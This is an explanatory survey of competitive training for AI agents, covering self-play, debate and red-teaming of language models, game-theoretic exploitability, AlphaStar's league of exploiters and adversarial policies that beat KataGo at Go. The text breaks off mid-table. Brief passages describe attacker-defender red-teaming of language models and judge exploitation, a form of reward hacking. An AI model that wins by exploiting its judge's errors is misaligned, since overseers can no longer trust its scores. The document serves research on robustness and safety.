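# Competition as a design tool for multi-agent systems: debate, red-teaming and game play compared

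## What it means to set agents against each other

Competitive training is a family of machine learning methods in which developers give two or more agents opposed objectives and let each learn from the contest. An agent is a program that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a small network that moves backgammon checkers or a large language model that writes paragraphs. In debate, two models argue for conflicting answers before a judge. In red-teaming, an attacker tries to make a defender misbehave. In game play, two models play a board or card game, and the rules determine the winner. An opponent that improves along with the learner provides endless practice at about the right difficulty, and one that looks for weaknesses should leave the learner with fewer of them. The second benefit is much harder to achieve than the first, and game theory helps explain why.

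### Learning by reward, and from oneself

These designs usually rest on reinforcement learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described the basic cycle, in which an agent observes a situation, produces an output, and receives a number, the reward, that grades the output. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it produces well-rewarded outputs more often. Unlike in supervised learning, nobody shows the agent the right answer. The reward also tends to come late, often only when a game is over, and the procedure must then divide the credit among all the moves that led to it.

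In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, or against a partner that trains at the same time. The idea is nearly as old as machine learning. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that scored board positions with a weighted sum of features. It looked several moves ahead, assumed the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and picked the move whose worst outcome was least bad, which is known as the minimax rule. For learning, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost some number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck. After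 28 games the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though Samuel found the learning erratic, partly because bad play by the opponent often caused the program to learn the wrong thing.

Tesauro's TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides. It started from random weights, so its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with fifty or sixty in human games. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board position as input, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

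It is unclear how much of this came from self-play and how much from Tesauro's learning rule. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried self-play without the learning rule. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly altered challengers, and changed the champion when a challenger won. This was enough to produce competitive backgammon play. Either self-play accounts for much of the success, or backgammon is well suited to this kind of learning, and Tesauro had already given reasons for suspecting the latter. Dice force the players into varied positions. Without dice, he warned, a program may explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on a horrible strategy that works only against itself. He cited failures of this kind in checkers and Go.

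### Opposed objectives away from the board

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues applied competition outside game playing with generative adversarial networks. One network produces images, a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and the first improves by producing images that the second mistakes for real. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) classes such networks as zero-sum games, but asymmetric ones, since the two players have different jobs. Researchers also began the adversarial training of image classifiers around 2014. For each training picture, an algorithm searches for a tiny change to the pixels that makes the classifier mislabel it, and the classifier then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. The search algorithm acts as the attacker and is limited to changes below a set size. The classifier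 becomes more robust to changes of that kind, but the method does not guarantee robustness to any other.

Language models made more elaborate contests possible. In a typical debate, two models defend different answers, a judge who may know less than either picks a winner, and one side's reward is the other's penalty. Self-RedTeam, the red-teaming system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has an attacker rewrite a request into a trickier prompt and a defender answer it. Other models then grade the exchange, and whatever raises the defender's score in the game lowers the attacker's. The system also adds small rewards for such things as correct formatting, so it is not exactly zero-sum. The defender loses if it refuses a harmless request, since it could otherwise win every round by refusing everything.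 For game play, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. At the end, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0.

Each of these contests has a judge that decides who won and so supplies the reward. The judge may be a person, a model or a program. A few lines of code can judge tic-tac-toe without error, but no such code exists for deciding whether an answer was harmful or an argument was sound. Red-teaming and debate therefore rely on judges that are sometimes wrong.

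### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the two payoffs always add up to some other constant, as when a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the game is constant-sum. It has the same equilibria, because adding a fixed amount to a player's payoffs doesn't change which choices are best for that player. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' objectives differ but are not exact opposites. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two prisoners who both lie serve 2 years each, two who both confess serve 7 each, and if only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. The years served add up to 4, 14 or 9, so the prisoners' interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

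A strategy is a rule for choosing moves, and a mixed strategy chooses among them at random with fixed probabilities. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent's strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both prisoners confessing is an equilibrium, although both would prefer that both lie.

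Equilibrium gives a stronger guarantee in two-player zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if such a game has finitely many moves and both players may randomise, the smallest limit one player can guarantee on its expected losses equals the largest expected gain the other can guarantee. This amount is called the value of the game. A player who adopts an equilibrium strategy can announce it in advance and still do no worse than the value on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee makes competition interesting to people who worry about safety. It does not hold in general for non-zero-sum games, where an opponent may depart from equilibrium and hurt both players.

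### Two sites and one guard

In a simple example, a defender has one guard to protect two sites, A and B. An attacker strikes one site without knowing where the guard stands. A strike on a guarded site does no damage. The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

| Defender's loss | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at B | 4 | 0 |

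Suppose the defender trains against an attacker that always strikes B. The defender learns to guard B and its losses in training fall to 0, but it loses 4 the first time an attacker strikes A.

If both sides learn, each switches to the best reply to the other's latest move. The guard starts at B, so the attacker moves to A and does 4 units of damage. The guard then moves to A, so the attacker goes back to B and does 1. The guard returns to B, and the sequence starts again. In this pattern, called cycling, each side keeps learning to counter the other's latest strategy, but old weaknesses return and the defender makes no lasting progress.

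The defender can lower its worst-case expected loss by choosing at random which target to guard. If it guards A with probability *p*, it loses 4(1 − *p*) on average when the attacker strikes A and *p* when the attacker strikes B. At *p* = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 for either target. A lower *p* raises the expected loss at A and a higher *p* raises it at B, so 0.8 is the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee. By the same reasoning, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to strike A with probability 0.2.

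Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best fitted to beat it. Always guarding B loses 4, always guarding A loses 1, and the mixture loses 0.8. No strategy in this game can bring the worst loss below 0.8, so researchers usually subtract that value, which gives 3.2, 0.2 and 0. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) defines exploitability on this scale as how much the players could gain by switching strategies, with zero exploitability being a Nash equilibrium. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that adding a mixed strategy to a set of opponents can lower exploitability more than adding any single pure one.

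Learning can find the mixture if each side responds to all of the other's past moves, not just the last one. The defender then guards A whenever more than a fifth of past strikes have fallen there, the attacker strikes A whenever the defender has guarded it less than four-fifths of the time, and the long-run frequencies converge to the equilibrium. Game theorists call this fictitious play. Zhang and colleagues describe a method derived from it for neural networks, in which the learner plays opponents drawn from all its earlier versions, and they consider this more robust than playing only the latest copy. At any given moment, however, the defender in this process still guards one site with certainty, and only its average strategy over time is hard to exploit. A developer who deploys the last version of a network may therefore be deploying one that always guards the same site. *Self-Play PSRO*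 avoids this by outputting the time-average of the strategy it learns.

Balduzzi and colleagues separate games into a transitive part, in which players have something like a skill rating and the higher-rated player tends to win, and a cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every win against one opponent comes with a loss against another. Self-play suits the transitive part. Under the Elo model, the learning signal is proportional to the chance of winning times the chance of losing. That product is 0.25 between equals, but about 0.01 against an opponent the learner beats 99 times in 100. The learner therefore gains little from a fixed opponent it has outgrown, while a copy of itself is always an even match. But self-play relies on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones, which is false in the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues propose training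 against a population of different opponents instead. In two resource allocation games with strong cycles, methods that did this performed far better than plain self-play. The best-known use of the idea is the league that trained the StarCraft program AlphaStar.

### A judge that miscounts

Suppose the judge now records only half the damage at A, so that a strike on an unguarded A counts as 2 when the true damage is still 4. The defender, which learns from the record, sets 2(1 − *p*) equal to *p* and guards A two-thirds of the time. This is an equilibrium of the recorded game, with a worst loss of 0.67, but the true expected loss from a strike on A is 4 × 1/3, or 1.33. The defender would have done better to guard A every time, which limits the true loss to 1.

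Further training would not help, because the defender has already found the exact solution of the wrong game. The training partner would not reveal the fault either, because it learns from the same record. It therefore strikes A only a third of the time, and the defender's true average loss against it is 0.89. The loss reaches the full 1.33 only against an attacker who goes by the real damage.

The guarantee therefore covers only what the judge measures, which may differ from what the designer wants. Samuel had met a cruder version of this problem with his checkers program, which always counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. He observed that if the programmer reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. Liu and colleagues attach the same condition to the safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam,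 under which the defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. If the judge's errors are regular enough to learn, a competitor may learn to win by exploiting them instead of by being right. This is judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking.

### Competition compared with what

If a model improves after being trained by competition, that alone is weak evidence in favour of competition, since most sensible training improves a model. The result needs a comparison, and there are three obvious candidates.

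Solo training involves no other agent, as when a model is rewarded for solving mathematics problems that a program can check. If solo training works as well as competitive training, the opponent was unnecessary. Fixed-opponent training uses an opponent that does not learn, such as a frozen model or a stored list of attacks. Comparing it with competitive training shows whether it matters that the opponent adapts. In cooperative training, the agents share a goal. The attacker in the example would become an inspector, who reports the unguarded site and receives more reward when the defender's losses fall. Comparing training with the attacker to training with the inspector separates the effect of opposition from the effect of having a second learner.

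Advocates of competition argue hardest against fixed opponents. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), Jaques, who co-wrote the Self-RedTeam and SPIRAL papers, argued that red-teaming a static model keeps turning up the same few exploits. If the defender patches each attack as soon as the attacker discovers it, the attacker has to look elsewhere, and she suggested that it will eventually cover the whole space of attacks. It is plausible that the attacker has to look elsewhere, but the two-site example casts doubt on whether it will eventually cover everything, because there too the defender patched every weakness immediately, and each patch opened the other site. Much depends on whether a real defender is limited in the way a single guard is. A language model can presumably learn to refuse one kind of dangerous request without forgetting how to refuse another,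 in which case its defences accumulate. But new training may instead weaken the old defences, and then the cycle would return. Only an experiment that tries the old attacks again on the new defender can show which happens.

These comparisons also need equal compute on each side, because competition uses a lot of it. If two debaters speak three times each, they write six passages before the judge starts reading. A single model could use the same compute to write six separate answers and take the most common one. If that does as well, the debate has not improved the result. In training, the opponent's moves and the judge's verdicts also use compute that a model learning alone could use for more practice. An experiment that counts only training steps can easily credit competition for gains that came from the extra compute.

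Average performance is how well a system does over some ordinary mix of cases, and worst-case robustness is how well it does against the opponent best fitted to beat it. The two measures can rank systems differently. If only 5% of real strikes fall on A, the defender that always guards B loses 0.2 on average, while the equilibrium mixture loses 0.8. Always guarding B remains better on average until a fifth of the strikes fall on A, but it loses 4 to any attacker who studies it and strikes A. Which defender is better depends on whether attackers choose targets out of habit or in response to the defender's policy.

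Most tests, including tournaments against many strong opponents, measure a strategy's average performance. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) notes that when a game has cycles, a strategy can beat others without being close to equilibrium. The paper instead measures exploitability by freezing a strategy and training a new adversary solely to beat it. This is laborious, because a single curve of exploitability during training took 27 adversaries, three for each of nine saved versions. It also gives only a lower estimate of exploitability, since an adversary that wins has found a real weakness, but a better one might have succeeded where it failed.

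## AlphaStar: a league of StarCraft opponents

AlphaStar is a program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. The AI company DeepMind trained it in 2019 against a population of opponents, some of which were included only to find its weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that it ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. They also tested the training system with parts removed, which gives some idea of how much the opponents contributed.

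The game itself serves as the judge and determines the winner without error. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is difficult because of its size. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10^26 possibilities. Players see only what their own units can see. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

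### Why the latest copy is a poor teacher

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post for general readers, illustrates a problem with self-play using three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, which counter each other roughly as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays only its latest copy needs to beat only the army that copy currently builds, so training can cycle through the same strategies. Some strategies are also easier to improve than others. The agent practises those, while the rest seem increasingly weak for lack of practice, and it drops them. It can then forget how to counter the dropped strategies without being penalised in training, although human opponents still use them.

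DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, in which an agent plays against all its earlier versions, did not produce strong StarCraft agents either. The agent wastes many games on versions it has long been able to beat, and it never faces an attack that none of them tried.

### Twelve learners with different jobs

DeepMind first trained one network per race to imitate human players by predicting their next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. These networks ranked above 84% of human players. Twelve learners then started from them, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. At intervals, the system saved a frozen copy of a learner and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 of these frozen copies.

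| Learner | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their saved copies when the current ones are too hard | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every saved copy |
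| League exploiter | All saved players | When it beats all of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each saved copy |

All twelve learners receive the same reward for winning, and the exploiters receive nothing extra for helping a main agent. They help through the matchmaking, because once an exploiter finds a winning attack, the main agent keeps being matched against its saved copy until it learns to beat it. Resetting the exploiters makes them look for different attacks.

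DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who practises one particular attack with you. The friend doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, and exploiters often aren't. An exploiter's strategy typically beats its target but loses to some other strategy. In the Protoss games, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumber main agents, but that would explain only a small part of the difference.

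The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters may instead have had too little training, because each one starts over every time and has at most 4 billion steps to catch a main agent that never stops learning. But the main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies, such as early flying units, which supports the claim of robustness.

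### Choosing opponents by difficulty

The league chooses saved opponents by a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_B is agent A's estimated chance of beating opponent B, then A meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual weighting is f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest. A larger p concentrates the games on them more sharply. The alternative is f_var(x) = x(1 − x), the learning signal under the Elo model, which favours opponents of about A's own level. Main exploiters use it, and so do main agents that are struggling.

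Here is how the rules would divide A's games among three opponents:

| A's chance of winning | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opponents equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f_var | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose A wins 90% of its games against 899 saved players and always loses to one exploiter. With uniform sampling, A meets the exploiter once in 900 games, so those losses barely affect its overall win rate. With f_hard and p = 2, A meets it in about one game in ten. The rule therefore pushes A to do well against its hardest opponent instead of its average one.

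### What AlphaStar achieved, and what each part contributed

The final agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg, and it was rated at Grandmaster level, the highest league, with each race. But most of its opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play.

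AlphaStar's developers studied the training system in a simpler setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps. On their Elo scale, an agent that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603. A league of main agents alone produced a main agent rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

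The exploiters made a bigger difference to relative population performance, which is the expected result when two leagues each choose the best mixture of their players against the other. It rose from 6% to 35% and then 62% as the league gained exploiters. I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The opponents in the Elo test included early exploiters from the full league, and the larger leagues probably used more compute because each exploiter is another network to train.

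The comparison of matchmaking rules, without exploiters, came out as follows:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best rule, but at a typical point in training it won less than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Ratings alone don't show this forgetting. Playing only past versions avoided most of it but produced much weaker agents, and mixing the two methods gave both strength and resistance to forgetting.

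Human data mattered even more than the choice of opponents. Without it, training reached a rating of only 149, well below the built-in "very easy" bot at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Using the imitation network only as a starting point for reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,020, a small gain for so many games. The rating rose to 1,400 when the agents were also penalized for straying from the imitation network's choices, and to 1,540 when they earned extra reward for following openings and unit choices sampled from human games. In total, human data added 1,391 points, compared with 284 from the exploiters. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but AlphaStar is weak evidence of what competition can do by itself.

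### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation for why a population helps much more in some games than in others. It pictures a game's strategies arranged by strength from bottom to top, with the width at each height showing how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to lose to everyone and few ways to play almost perfectly. In between there are many styles of similar strength, each with its own counter, so the shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

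Very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, provably exist. Suppose each player uses its early moves only to signal an identity number. Both players then look up the winner in a shared table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through every strategy, and its size depends on how much the players can signal before the result is settled. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go for at least 2^1000. No person would play like this, but a learning algorithm can move among bad strategies that a person would never consider.

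A population of opponents can stop a learner from winning by switching between equally strong strategies. If the only opponent plays rock, the learner can win by switching to paper, which is no stronger overall. If the population contains rock, paper and scissors, none of the three beats them all, so the learner has to find a better strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of such games, a population at least as large as the relevant layer of strategies guarantees progress. The population has to be largest at middling skill, where the layers are widest, and can be smaller towards the top.

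Their experiments fit this account. They sampled about 1,000 agents for most of the games and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, but those above some critical size reached the strongest agent in almost every real game. A single opponent was enough in an artificial game with no cycles, while no population was large enough in one made entirely of cycles.

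The account also suggests that imitation helped AlphaStar by starting it at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles of strategies that beat one another. DeepMind's own explanation is that random play would almost never find a winning sequence of thousands of actions. The ablations can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence from StarCraft is limited to AlphaStar's 900 saved players, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of that league may not be the shape of the game. Some games have a different shape. In Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, the circles grow wider as players get stronger, because the best players must mix over more allocations. The game with two sites and one guard resembles a small version of Blotto. If defending a language model is more like Blotto than like Go, a defender will need diverse attackers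 even when it is very good.

### Cost, speed and defeats

The obvious objection to the league is that it needs so much computing power. Each of the twelve learners used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, or about 46 chip-years in total. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with fewer resources. On AlphaStar's schedule, a single exploiter period would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew worse as training continued. So an exploiter is useful only if it has enough training to challenge the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) addresses this problem by trying to train exploiters on less data.

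Others doubted that the contests with humans were fair. In December 2018 a preliminary AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. Unlike human players, it did not have to move a camera to see the map, and it had looser limits on its actions. A prototype with a camera then lost to Komincz. The version that reached Grandmaster used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Wünsch judged these conditions fair, though he also co-wrote the paper. The ablations are better evidence, and they suggest that superhuman clicking was not what made AlphaStar strong. Halving the permitted speed lowered its rating by only 4 Elo points, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392.

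AlphaStar still lost 29 of its 90 final games, and Komincz said he could spot some of its weaknesses. These losses to excellent players are less worrying than the possibility that an opponent trained specifically against AlphaStar could beat it nearly every time, which the ladder games cannot rule out.

### Leagues in 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects keep the sampling rule and drop the exploiters. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), an agent learns a fighting game by playing its current self 80% of the time and saved versions of itself otherwise, with the saved versions weighted by f_hard with p = 1/2. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents prioritised sampling as a way to avoid the time fictitious self-play wastes on opponents that are too weak or too strong. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning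 with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) combines a small league with scripted opponents, and its whole training run takes about 240 million steps, compared with the 2 billion that AlphaStar's main agents took between saved copies.

Language models have also been trained in populations. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains teachers that set problems and students that solve them, and a teacher gets a higher reward for problems that its own student finds hard. To save memory, all members share one frozen model and differ only in small sets of added weights. In red-teaming, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against several defenders improves diversity. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses weak opponents for a different purpose than AlphaStar does. Its poker agent plays against deliberately flawed players so that it learns to exploit their mistakes.

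*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared racing drones trained alone, together with three others, against their own past versions, and in a league that added solo-trained and jointly trained opponents to those past versions. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the solo-trained drones were fastest, at 4.93 seconds a lap, but crashed out of most races. The league-trained drones took 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate.

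The paper's main result is that league training led to 50% fewer collisions than solo training. This comparison favors the league because the solo-trained drones could not observe their opponents. The jointly trained drones could, and they almost always avoided each other when they raced their own training partners. When each raced copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%, compared with about 90% for the league. But training against past versions alone also reached about 90% in these four-drone races. The league did better only in races with more drones, and its own completion rate fell to 56% with eight. Racing is also not zero-sum, since a collision can put both drones out of the race.

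Other results are less encouraging for leagues. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis, uses newly trained adversaries to measure exploitability in a fighting game. League training and PSRO, a method that keeps adding best responses to a population, both improved on a model trained as a single player, but the adversary still beat the league-trained agent about 94% of the time. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exploitability exactly in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods derived from fictitious play, or from repeatedly adding best responses, did not outperform generic reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaStar's exploiters may still have been useful, since StarCraft is far larger and exploitability can't be computed exactly there. But a population has to do better than a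 well-tuned simple method to be worth the extra computation. There was already some sign that simple methods could be strong in AlphaStar's own table, where plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rule.

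## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that weak players can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran a test that AlphaStar's ladder games left open. They trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting far above human level, although it loses to amateurs. KataGo is therefore a clearer case than AlphaStar of a program that is very strong without being robust.

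In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They try to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. Go should be a good setting for building a robust program because the game is zero-sum and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. The rules also determine the winner without error, so a faulty judge can't be the cause of any weakness in KataGo.

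### How KataGo learns

KataGo follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

Before moving, KataGo uses this network to search a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, each time choosing the move c with the highest

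V(c) + α · π(c) · √(n − 1) / (1 + n_c).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after c, π(c) is the policy's probability for c, n and n_c are the numbers of visits to the current position and to c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates its averages. Each walk is one visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo tends to play the move it has visited most.

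Training adjusts the policy to imitate the result of the search, and the value to predict who won the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network learns them, and the next search starts from a better network. KataGo learns almost entirely from positions that arise when it plays itself. By 2022, its network without any search was about as good as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo was much stronger than the best humans.

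### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make a particular opponent play badly. In 2019, Gleave and other colleagues tried the idea on simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. Their adversaries often won just by making the victim change its movements slightly. But the robots were below human level, which may be the only reason they were vulnerable.

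Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its tree search chose the adversary's moves in the usual way but sampled the replies from KataGo's policy, so it planned against how KataGo actually plays. The adversary trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A network with random weights would lose every game to a strong opponent, so training began against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, it faced later versions, and then versions with more search.

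The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training for the equivalent of only 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre chip. It left stray stones in territory that KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended with the stray stones cancelling KataGo's points for that territory. Human players would usually agree to remove such stones before counting, but KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games and was configured to use them. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

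They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, which exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the whole ring. A human can easily defend by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

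This cyclic attack also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and giving it more visits did not help. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

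### A weakness that people can use

The attack is much easier to copy than it was to find. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without help from a computer. *Human games*, a page of the project's records, reports that he beat a top KataGo bot on the online server KGS in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that should be enough for a professional to beat any opponent, human or machine. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

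The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted that they would move like KataGo. Even these few wins are surprising for a player that novices can beat, and the problem is evidently not confined to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also compare their result with an attack by Timbers and colleagues that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

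Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top account of games, in which cycles become rarer as players get stronger. The account may still describe ordinary players well. Czarnecki and colleagues based it on samples of agents, which are unlikely to include one that plays badly against everyone except one particular champion.

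### Why self-play left the gap

Ring-shaped groups rarely matter in strong play, so self-play produces few examples of them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule works in almost every normal position but fails on large rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later defences, he argued that self-play explores normal positions reasonably well but leaves many flaws in positions like these. Each adversary then finds one or two of the flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and does not search for others.

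Self-play can provide very little training signal for correcting KataGo's misjudgment of rings. Suppose rings arise in one self-play game in 100,000, and misjudging them loses the game 90% of the time. Correcting the error would raise the win rate in self-play by only 0.0009 percentage points. The actual signal would be even smaller because KataGo's opponent in self-play has the same network. If both sides think a ring is safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the error is unlikely to affect the result. But an adversary that can produce a ring in every game would win 90% of them.

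An exact equilibrium strategy would hold up even against an opponent that plays strange moves. In practice, training stops when two copies of the program have nearly stopped improving against each other. The result is an approximate equilibrium only in the kinds of position they have practised, where their errors are small. A different opponent could lead the game into other positions, where there is no guarantee that the program will play well.

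### Three attempts at a defence

If lack of practice is the problem, KataGo should improve when it practises these positions. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search, according to the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

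Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. Each time they trained new adversaries against the defended program, with these results:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or the other victim's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute, relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
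| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
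| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New "atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network architecture | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

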